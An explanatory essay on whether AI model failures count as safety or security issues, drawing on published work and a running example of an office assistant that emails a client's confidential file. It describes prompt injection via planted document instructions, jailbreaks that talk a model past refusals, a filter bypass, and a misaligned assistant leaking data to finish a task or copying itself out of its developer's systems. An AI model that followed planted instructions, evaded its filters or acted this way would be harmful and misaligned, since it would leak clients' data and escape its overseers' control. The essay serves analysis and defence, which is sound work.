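# How calling an AI failure a security issue or a safety issue changes who handles it

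## What do safety, security and model failure mean?

AI safety is the work of preventing an AI system from harming people or its surroundings, whether or not anyone intends the harm. AI security is the work of protecting an AI system, and what it has access to, from people or programs that try to make it fail, leak information or obey them. A model failure is any behaviour of an AI model that its developer or operator did not want and that causes or could cause harm. Safety and security overlap because an attacker can make a system harm someone. The same failure can therefore be called a safety issue, a security issue or both. Safety and security staff often have different training, methods and rules, so the name can affect who handles the failure.

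Consider an office assistant, a language model that can read a company's files and send email on the company's behalf. It emails a client's confidential file to a stranger. This could come about in at least four ways:

- (a) The model made a mistake, for instance by confusing two people with similar names.
- (b) A document that the model read contained an instruction to send the file, and the model followed it.
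- (c) A user talked the model past its refusal to send the file.
- (d) The model had a task to finish, and sending the file helped it to finish.

The client suffers the same loss each time, but fixing one cause may not fix another. For example, better matching of names and addresses would not stop the model from following an instruction that somebody planted in a document.

### Direction of harm and cause of harm

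Engineers have two long-standing ways of telling safety from security. One is by the direction of the harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, writes that safety aims to prevent a system from harming its environment, while security aims to prevent agents or conditions in the environment, often hostile ones, from harming the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, credits the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby with a shorter version, in which safety is about the system harming the environment and security is about the environment harming the system. Zhao adds that this is not a complete definition.

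The other way to distinguish safety from security is by cause. According to *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), the fundamental difference is whether there is an intelligent and purposefully malicious adversary. Safety then means controlling recognised hazards, mostly environmental conditions and human error, which engineers expect to stay within certain limits. An adversary has no reason to respect those limits and will look for interactions that the designers never considered. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly reports that engineers have traditionally used "safety" to mean protection from unintentional harm and "security" to mean protection from intentional harm.

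The two tests often agree, but not always. In one of Zhao's examples, a cyberattack makes a train's brakes fail. The train injures its passengers, so this is a safety failure by direction, but it is a security failure by cause because an attacker brought it about. A flood that destroys a company's servers gives the opposite result. It is a security failure by direction because the harm comes into the system from its surroundings, but a safety failure by cause because nobody attacked anything.

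Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe cases like the train as a causal chain in which an adversary compromises some property of the system, the system begins to behave abnormally, and this behaviour damages people or things around it. The chain starts with a security failure and ends in the kind of harm that safety work tries to prevent. Safety measures can also create openings for attackers. Zhao mentions remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords, which exist to keep equipment safe but also give intruders a way in.

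Sorting by cause is hard in practice because it requires knowing what the person behind the failure wanted. Qi and colleagues point to casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of the harm this can cause. Whoever investigates the office assistant's email may have a log of what a user typed but no evidence of the user's intent.

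### Hazards, threats and failures

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Risk is an estimate of how likely the hazard is to occur and how severe the result would be. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is that a language model's output encodes bias for or against particular groups. Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical", because several people could suffer physical or mental injury, and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. For the office assistant, one hazard is that the model can send files outside the company without anyone checking.

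Security specialists more often begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what must be protected. A threat model for the office assistant might describe an outsider who can send documents to the company but cannot log in to its systems, and who wants the client files. What needs protecting usually comes under three headings:

- Confidentiality means that restricted information does not reach anyone without authorisation. Attackers have, for instance, recovered long passages of training data from chatbots.
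- Integrity means that a system and its data stay free of unauthorised manipulation. Someone who slips false examples into a model's training data violates it.
- Availability means that the people entitled to use a system can do so when they need to.

These properties explain a disagreement over jailbreaks that Qi and colleagues describe. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the usual example is a request for help building a bomb. Critics argue that the resulting instructions are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak creates no real hazard. From a security point of view, refusal is a property the system should have kept, so an attack that removes it has broken the system's integrity even if the answer is useless. Both sides can be right about the same output, because the critics are judging its effect on the world while the security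 view concerns the state of the system.

Confidentiality, however, can be lost without an attacker. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000, as Zhao summarises it, defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. By that definition, even the email that the assistant sent by mistake is a security failure, because a stranger now holds a restricted file. The direction of harm is unclear here too, because the leak can be seen as harm to the system, if the file counts as part of it, or as harm by the system to the client, who is outside it.

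Three more terms come from work on AI models. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's or operator's wishes. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary. In cybersecurity, it tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, but Khlaaf observes that AI developers have mostly used the term for probing a model for harmful outputs.

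The four versions of the office assistant's failure then sort as follows, if the file is treated as the client's and outside the system.

| Why the model sent the file | Usual name | By direction of harm | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It made a mistake | Error | Safety | Safety |
| (b) It followed an instruction in a document | Prompt injection | Security, then safety | Security |
| (c) A user talked it past a refusal | Jailbreak | Security, then safety | Security, if the user meant harm |
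| (d) Sending the file helped it finish a task | Misalignment | Safety | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because it involved no attacker and no slip. If security requires a malicious adversary, the case falls under safety by default, unless we count the model itself as the adversary, as some AI researchers are willing to.

The meaning of "failure" also matters in that version. Engineers commonly use the word more narrowly than the definition of model failure given above. Khlaaf, following another international standard, applies it to a system that can no longer perform a required function, or do so within specified limits. A system can cause harm without failing in this sense. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car whose specification requires it to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road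 user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that cut sharply in front of a cyclist to reach its lane would meet its specification but break the safety requirement. Similarly, the office assistant finished its task, but did so by sending out the file.

Khlaaf also concludes from this that alignment is not a form of safety, because what people want from a system is a requirement, and a system that does exactly what they want can still hurt somebody. Many AI researchers would dispute that conclusion.

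### Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

In aviation, safety and security are different jobs. Safety governance, as Qi and colleagues describe it, covers standards for aircraft and procedures for operating them, to prevent accidents and limit the harm they cause. Aviation security screens passengers and cargo, strengthens cockpit doors and puts armed officers on flights. The two systems draw on different expertise and resources. They also deal with different causes, such as a worn part or a hijacker, even when the resulting crash would kill the same passengers.

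The distinction is similar in nuclear power. *New Trends in Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2012), the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a seminar in Beijing, gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) definitions. Nuclear safety means protecting workers, the public and the environment from radiation by running plants properly, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts that involve nuclear material or facilities.

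Safety and security can also call for opposite habits at nuclear sites. Afanasyeva (2020) names the handling of information as the most significant difference between the two cultures. Safety staff try to spread information widely so that an accident at one plant does not recur at another. Security staff restrict it because details could help an intruder. Qi and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, report that US officials often found it more feasible to share safety technologies with other countries, since sharing security information could have exposed weaknesses at home. The classification mattered in practice because of what the information would have revealed, and renaming it would not have changed that.

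The division between safety and security left a gap in the regulation of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for device safety, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers explicitly considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed legislation that required them to. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that a safety framework does not cover security unless someone explicitly includes it. If an intruder changes the dose that a device delivers, the harm runs from the device to the patient, which makes it a safety failure, yet risk assessments had been leaving such attacks out. More devices were also connecting to networks in those years, so the wording of the older rules is probably only part of the explanation.

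Other industries have not settled on common meanings for safety and security. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The framework makes explicit which distinction a given industry uses, without imposing a definition, so that engineers from different fields can discover early in a project that they mean different things.

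### Languages with one word for both

Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for safety and security. French *sécurité* also covers both, which Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, says often confuses even informed readers. Donnelly, Hazel and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in Translation*, a conference poster on nuclear security, count four of the six official United Nations languages that have one word for both. They report that international meetings on nuclear security often stall while participants try to work out what the term means.

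Translators have tried to solve the problem by adding an adjective, commonly "radiation" for safety and "physical" for security, but Donnelly and colleagues think this created new difficulties. "Physical protection" suggests guards, gates and guns, and draws attention away from dishonest insiders and from keeping accurate accounts of nuclear material. They also describe bodies historically responsible for safety that are given security as an afterthought, without the authority to impose requirements on the organisations involved. This is similar to the question of who is responsible for an AI failure, although Donnelly and colleagues claim only that translation may aggravate these problems, and their poster documents no particular case.

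The confusion also appears in official writing. The English text of an article by Surchina, a third secretary at the Russian Foreign Ministry, uses "nuclear safety" for the protection of nuclear materials and facilities, which is roughly what the IAEA calls security. Still, countries sometimes did similar work under different labels. The Stanley Foundation, a US policy organisation, noted that the United States treated the removal of spent, highly enriched fuel from research reactors as a nuclear security priority, while Russia planned to remove all spent fuel from its research reactors as part of its nuclear safety effort. The foundation attributed the difference to various reasons, some of them historical, so vocabulary was at most one of them.

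American and Chinese specialists dealt with the problem partly by agreeing on terms. The National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) lists about 1,000 terms and came out of 20 years of joint discussions. Chinese nuclear experts have also begun to translate security as *anbao*, a word closer to "guarding", according to *China*, a Eurasia Review analysis of how the country understands nuclear security.

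Zhao wants Chinese computer scientists to adopt *anbao* as well, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update could change how the car perceives the road, which would invalidate the developers' argument. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but not ask for a threat model. The example is plausible but hypothetical, and Zhao cites no review that went wrong this way.

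Using a single word for safety and security can also be helpful. *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li, 2015) explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means avoiding damage from any cause, and that Chinese policy assumes safety and security are sometimes entangled and need handling together. Li uses this to explain why China keeps its nuclear weapons at a low level of alert. A higher level might deter enemies more strongly but would raise the risk of an accidental launch, and a government that weighs both dangers together may accept weaker deterrence to reduce that risk. Li traces this approach to a holistic philosophy, which the vocabulary also reflects.

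Qi and colleagues foresee a misunderstanding about AI between governments that both use the English terms. The United States might propose an international agreement on "AI safety" and mean it to include security, while its partners, used to nuclear negotiations that separate safety from security, expect an agreement about accidents.

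## How have AI researchers drawn the line between the two?

Research on attacks against machine learning developed within computer security, while research called "AI safety" began with the fear that a powerful system might cause harm that nobody intended. For years the two groups mostly worked on different problems. They came to share one when chatbots began refusing harmful requests and users found ways around the refusals. Researchers have proposed several incompatible ways to divide that problem between security and safety.

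### Spam filters and cleaning robots

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning, to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and still leave it readable. Real spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and added words typical of legitimate email. In 2005 they began to put the message in an attached image, which text filters could not read. Filter makers responded with software that extracted text from images, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat the software. Researchers who studied these attacks and defenses used the vocabulary of computer security, including threat models and violations of integrity and availability.

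The field became much better known from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers treated 2014 as the start of the field and rediscovered what earlier researchers knew.

According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff, early work on AI safety took shape from the mid-2000s around hypothetical systems with general or superhuman intelligence. It aimed to keep such systems from harming people, whereas cybersecurity protects systems from malicious people.

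*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents in ordinary machine learning systems. It defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. Without anyone attacking it, the robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or cover up a mess if its reward depends on there being no visible mess.

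Near the end, the paper lists security among several related problems, including privacy, fairness and abuse. A footnote distinguishes security problems, where someone attacks a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recognition system, from abuse, as when a criminal trains a hacking system and uses it to break into a website. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, still divides risks in much the same way, into misbehaviour without an adversary, inputs that attackers construct, and attackers' own use of AI.

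### Security problems as part of safety

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, drew the line elsewhere. Two of the four authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Carlini had helped to break many proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. They define machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. This definition does not mention intent, so attacks fit under it as easily as accidents. Three of their four research areas openly include attacks:

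- Robustness means withstanding both freak events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring includes spotting malicious use and finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. In one example, a face recognition system at a door admits an attacker who wears a particular piece of jewellery.
- Systemic safety includes defence against cyberattacks, because an intruder could take control of a machine learning system through the ordinary software around it.

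The remaining area is alignment, and Hendrycks and colleagues included defence against attackers there too, for a technical reason. A developer may use one neural network to score another's behaviour. Training then rewards the second network for whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the scoring. This resembles an attack with adversarial examples, except that no person intends it. Sorting by cause would make the attacker's input a security issue and the exploited score a safety issue, but the same defence might help with both.

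Other definitions of AI safety differ on whether it includes malicious use. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that mentions only unintended behaviour, and one from Wikipedia that includes misuse. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts preventing use "for nefarious purposes" as part of safety.

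Some researchers regretted how broad the term "AI safety" had become. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) recalls that people popularised "AI existential safety" to resist this dilution. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Someone who said "AI safety" in those years could therefore mean human survival, reliable products, protection from criminals or all three.

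### Jailbreaks after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It had used methods from alignment research to train ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. In these methods, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Users soon found ways around the refusals. In an early jailbreak, the user claimed to be a researcher studying the harms of language models and asked ChatGPT for examples of what a model should not say.

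In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) treated such tricks as a problem of both alignment and adversarial examples. They asked whether a model still follows its developer's principles when someone deliberately gives it the worst possible input. They also distinguished jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, from prompt injections, where the attacker is a third party and the user is honest. Their example of a prompt injection is a virtual assistant that leaks its user's emails, which is almost the same as version (b) of the office assistant's failure. They concluded that alignment techniques that ignore adversarial inputs were unlikely to remove the practical security risks of language models.

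A jailbreak is hard to place in the 2016 scheme. Someone who talks the office assistant out of a refusal attacks a legitimate system and then uses it to harm the client, so the act is both security and abuse as the footnote defines them. It is also a failure of safety training. Qi and colleagues suggest judging that training separately for ordinary use and under attack. A refusal that a determined attacker can defeat may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm, and in their view people wrongly dismiss such measures altogether because jailbreaks exist. Protecting the refusal from attackers is a separate task, and alignment training alone is not enough for it.

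### Evidence of separate communities

Qi and colleagues also collected signs that safety and security research remained separate. The most concrete sign was in funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, whose call for proposals excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". Meanwhile, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception to defend AI systems against adversarial attacks.

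The NSF's list of safety characteristics included resilience to rare extreme events and reliability under human error, which make up about half of what Hendrycks and colleagues call robustness. The programme explicitly excluded the other half, so a team with a new defence against jailbreaks could not have won this money by arguing that jailbreaks cause harm. The boundary therefore directly affected who could do the work, though the word "safe" in the programme's title would not have been enough to do so without the explicit exclusion. The contrast with DARPA is weaker evidence, because a military agency has its own reasons to worry about adversaries and the scope of one programme does not show what the NSF funded elsewhere.

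Qi and colleagues searched the technical report on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security". All five were general uses unrelated to the security of AI. The researchers present this as evidence that developers treat security thinking as marginal in their reports.

The count shows that Meta's writers strongly preferred one word over the other, but not whether they considered attackers, because a writer who follows the usage of Hendrycks and colleagues would discuss attackers under "safety". Searching for words such as "adversarial" or "jailbreak" would have been a better test, and reading the experiments would have been better still. Qi and colleagues also claim that such reports seldom examine adversarial weaknesses systematically. That claim matters more than the count, which doesn't establish it and covers only Llama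 2, one model from one company.

Records of who works with whom would be stronger evidence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Researchers could be separated in this way even if they all used the same words. But the paper did not study security. Anyone doing a similar study of safety and security would first have to decide which field papers on adversarial robustness belong to, which is itself in dispute.

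### Four proposals

Qi and colleagues accept that different communities will keep their own definitions of safety and security, but they ask anyone who manages AI risk to name the two as separate objectives rather than use one word for both. They fear that officials may otherwise leave security out of rules that researchers meant to cover it.

Khlaaf wants AI developers to adopt the terms of safety engineering, under which alignment is a system requirement rather than a form of safety. Khlaaf argues that confusing alignment with safety has let developers avoid safety work by showing that a system does what it was intended to do. Many in the industry define safety in the way Khlaaf rejects. Cisco (2025), for example, describes AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

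Khlaaf also treats a threat as a type of hazard, so a safety analysis can include a threat model. Khlaaf thinks a threat model is less able to include a safety analysis, because threat modelling is poorly suited to measuring the harm a system does to its surroundings.

In a short blog post, *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, Thacker (2023) uses "AI security" as the overarching term. Within it, alignment means trying to "prevent AI from killing us", and safety means preventing a model from saying harmful things, such as racist remarks or instructions for a bomb. Thacker adds narrower categories, including application security, which covers weaknesses that often appear when developers attach new functions to a model, and model security, which covers theft of the model and tampering with its training data. Thacker wants the terms to help people find the right course, job advertisement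 or online community. The post does not argue for the hierarchy, and Thacker says that the terms are not fixed.

Lin and colleagues want a sharp boundary between safety and security, and they explain it with an example from computer networking. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To guard against noise, she attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the result differs, he knows the message changed on the way. A checksum does not stop Eve, who can intercept the message, alter it and attach a new checksum to match. Alice needs a message authentication code to guard against Eve. This code is calculated from the message and a secret key that only Alice and Bob hold, so Eve cannot make a valid one without the key.

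Lin and colleagues compare AI safety to protecting a message from noise, and AI security to protecting it from an eavesdropper. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks. They place misaligned objectives under safety, and jailbreaks and prompt injections under security.

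The table applies each proposal to two versions of the office assistant's failure. None of the four discusses this example, so the entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Proposal | (c) A user talked the assistant past its refusal | (d) Sending the file helped it finish a task |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Safety, with a threat model as part of the analysis | Safety, whether or not the model was aligned |
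| Thacker | Security, probably application security | Security, with no obvious subcategory |
| Qi and colleagues | Both: the client's loss and the broken refusal | Mainly safety |
| *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Security, if the user meant harm | Safety |

Version (d) fits poorly into Thacker's categories because they date from a time when people mainly worried about what chatbots said. Emailing a file is an action rather than a harmful remark, and it is far less serious than killing someone.

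Khlaaf's proposal works well when motives are uncertain. The analyst starts from the harm, such as a stranger obtaining a client's file, and looks for every way it could happen. But safety analysts may overlook attacks, as happened with medical devices in the United States. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem by naming both safety and security as objectives, but they don't specify who decides when the two conflict. They acknowledge that such conflicts occur, for example when training a model to resist attacks makes it less accurate in ordinary use.

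Lin and colleagues propose a boundary based on intent, which makes version (c) hard to classify. Suppose the user was an employee who wrongly believed that the stranger was the client's new lawyer, and who rephrased the request until the assistant complied. By their definition this is a safety case, because the employee intended no harm. But their own comparison suggests that it is a security case. A checksum is useless against Eve because she adapts to it, and the honest employee also adapted to the assistant's refusals. A thief who kept rephrasing the request would get past those refusals too.

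The same applies to version (d) if the assistant tried several routes before one of them got the file out. A defence that assumes random mistakes will do badly against a model that keeps trying new routes, even though no person meant any harm. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, places alignment under safety, but stopping an AI agent from copying itself out of its developer's systems under security. Under that division, if a misaligned agent copies itself out, the misalignment is a safety issue and the copying is a security issue.

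Security specialists have begun to treat attacks by AI systems themselves as security issues. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society and on an expert workshop. Participants ranked threat modelling of "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, fifth among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security. Some of the authors, as the paper discloses, work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring of AI agents, and they would gain from a broad definition of security. The paper also lists agreed terminology among its priorities, so the field had not settled where to draw the line as of July 2026.

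### Does a jailbreak matter if the answer is harmless?

The disagreement over useless bomb-making instructions also arises in milder cases. Suppose a user persuades the office assistant, which had first refused, to send a stranger a press release that is already on the company's website. Someone who judges failures by their harm could reasonably close the case, since nobody lost anything, but someone responsible for the refusal would want to know why it failed, because the next file might be confidential.

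Researchers often choose harmless outputs as the targets of their attacks. Carlini and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model produced a chosen word, such as a swear word. A swear word does little damage, but a program can easily detect it, and it shows that the attacker can make the model say something its developer trained it not to say.

Qi and colleagues defend this approach as a normal use of abstraction in security. Researchers can study the guardrail on its own while the harm is still moderate, to prepare for more capable models that would do more harm. The critics' argument depends on how good the models' answers are, so it weakens as models improve, even if the jailbreak stays the same.

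An earlier argument about adversarial examples, made by researchers who took security seriously, gives the critics some support. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers that proposed defences against tiny changes to images. Many of these papers claimed a security purpose, often using the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. They found no real case in which an attacker needed an unnoticeable change. They asked researchers either to describe a realistic attacker or to give another reason for the work, such as understanding how neural networks fail.

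By this standard, breaking a property of the system is a security problem only if somebody would gain from it and has no easier route. A jailbreak that yields poor bomb-making instructions may fail this test if better ones are available elsewhere. Version (c) passes easily, because the assistant may be an outsider's only way to reach the client's file.

Gilmer and colleagues also found that solutions to the simplified problem did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack, although some of the problem's inventors had hoped they would. Goodfellow, one of those inventors, co-authored the critique. The case for studying harmless jailbreaks rests on a similar hope that defences developed on swear words and naive recipes will still work when the model can reveal dangerous information.

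## How do the two labels change threat assumptions and methods?

People who treat a model failure as a safety issue usually ask how often it will happen and how much harm it will do, while those who treat it as a security issue ask whether somebody could cause it on purpose. These questions need different mathematics and can lead to opposite opinions of the same safeguard. Neither approach was designed for a model that looks for its own way around a restriction.

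### Average loss and worst-case loss

Qi and colleagues describe the prevention of accidents in machine learning as risk minimisation, in which a developer tries to make the average loss as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], for (x, y) from D

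- x is an input, such as a photograph or a request to the office assistant, and y is the correct response to it.
- D is the distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs the system meets and how often it meets each of them.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's response gets worse.
- E is the expected value, an average in which common inputs count for more than rare ones.

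Developers train a model by searching for the θ that makes R smallest. To train a language model to refuse harmful requests, they collect many examples of such requests, which stand in for D, and make the model less likely to comply with them.

For security, Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each input before the model receives it:

W(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], for (x, y) from D and δ from S

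Here δ (delta) is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. S is a threat model in mathematical form. For photographs, it might contain every change too small for a person to notice. The "max" means that the attacker picks the change that causes the largest loss. The developer looks for parameters that keep even this loss small.

W still contains an average because the attacker starts from somebody else's photograph. A chatbot user who attempts a jailbreak writes the whole request, so the average drops out and the relevant measure is the largest loss that any request the attacker could make can cause.

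If W is close to zero, practically no attack in S works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A low R doesn't guarantee this, because a disastrous input that rarely occurs barely changes the average. But W covers only the attacks in S, so if S contains only tiny changes to pictures, W doesn't account for the bag over the stop sign.

W is also hard to calculate except in trivial cases, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains, so researchers search for the most damaging change they can find. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and never found a much larger loss. This suggests that nothing much worse exists, but doesn't prove it. A measured worst case is therefore a lower limit on W, because a better attacker may do more damage. Under the strongest attacks in their tests, their best models still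 recognised more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs.

### How the same filter can succeed and fail

Suppose that many companies use the office assistant and together send it ten million requests a day. Once in every million requests, it emails a confidential file to a stranger:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 leaks a day

The developer adds a filter that checks outgoing attachments and stops 90% of these leaks, reducing the average from ten a day to one. If the leaks are independent, about 37% of days now pass without a leak. Before the filter, a day without one would have occurred about once every 60 years.

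Then an attacker discovers that a phrase in a document triggers the leak, and that the filter checks attachments but not text pasted into the body of an email. The attacker sends companies documents that contain the phrase and an instruction to paste the text, and every attempt succeeds. Qi and colleagues make the general point that an attacker who controls what triggers a failure can cause it every time, even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

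The table shows what happens if the attacker makes 100 attempts a day.

| Source of the leaks | Leaks a day without the filter | Leaks a day with the filter | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| The attacker | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Both together | 110 | 101 | 8% |

The filter is the same in every row, but its success rate falls from 90% to 8% because the inputs change. The attacker collects 100 files a day, yet the overall average hardly reveals the problem. With 101 leaks in about ten million requests, the developer could truthfully report that the assistant handles 99.999% of requests without a leak.

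A safety team wants to know how many clients will have a file leaked tomorrow if people keep using the assistant as they do today. This team considers nine fewer leaks a day a success and thinks removing the filter would hurt real clients. A security team wants to know whether someone who is after a particular file can get it. The filter doesn't stop that person, so the security team considers it broken.

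Both teams answer their own question correctly, but people make mistakes when they use one team's answer for the other's question. A manager might scrap the filter because an attacker got past it, or tell a law firm with determined enemies that the filter stops 90% of leaks.

Qi and colleagues argue for keeping safeguards that attackers can beat. They draw on a 2019 image recognition study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which found that a defence attackers could bypass still made a model considerably better at coping with common image distortions. Watermarks, the hidden marks that identify text or pictures as made by AI, similarly help people recognise such material when nobody tries to remove the mark, but a determined attacker can remove it. Qi and colleagues worry that lawmakers write rules suited to situations without attackers and expect those rules to work against attackers too.

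An attacker may get past the filter just by trying repeatedly. If the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who knows the trigger has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A program can make 22 attempts in minutes.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer from a safety-trained model. The study put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five such models. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, the single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Among 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. All five are small models that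 anyone can download, so the numbers may not hold for the leading commercial ones.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B tied at 1.6% on single answers, so a company whose users ask each question once would have little reason to prefer either. A company that expects persistent attackers might prefer Qwen, which reached 63.9% after 10,000 answers. That was somewhat better than Llama, though neither result is reassuring.

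### Estimating rare failures

A developer who tests a thousand ordinary requests has only about a 0.1% chance of triggering a one-in-a-million failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate each test request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if that chance is tiny. They then measure how the highest of these chances rises with the number of requests, and extend the trend to the number expected in real use.

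Researchers used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000 requests. For misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but even a rough forecast lets a developer act before the first failure.

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and the misuse tests simulated attackers who do not adapt. A real attacker who changes tactics after each refusal violates both assumptions, so the forecast may be far too low.

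Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer by sampling from an altered copy that gives such answers more readily. They count the copy's harmful answers and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to give it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They also found that rewording a request, even with no intent to attack, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from another.

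### Hazard analysis and threat modelling

Khlaaf adapts a form of hazard analysis from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. Analysts using it multiply the probability of each hazard by its severity to get a hazard risk index, decide how much risk is tolerable, and add safeguards where a hazard exceeds that level. Safety engineers commonly give each safeguard a target for how often it may fail when needed. The filter in the example fails one time in ten.

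Khlaaf also wants developers to define an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. The developer of the office assistant would have to say whether it may read documents from strangers. That decision determines what belongs in D, and should also prompt someone to ask what strangers might put in their documents.

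Security teams use threat modelling to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* calls these weaknesses vulnerabilities and lists them as one of the three elements of a security problem, along with the asset and the adversary. The office assistant is vulnerable because it will follow instructions in documents that outsiders send. Security teams often score vulnerabilities to decide which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for instance, rates them from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much damage this would do to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

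| | Handled as a safety issue | Handled as a security issue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A possible harm | An asset and a possible attacker |
| Ranking | Severity and likelihood | Ease of attack and damage to the system |
| Usual remedy for a model | Further training | A patch or fewer permissions |
| Evidence that it worked | A lower failure rate | No successful attack after a determined search |

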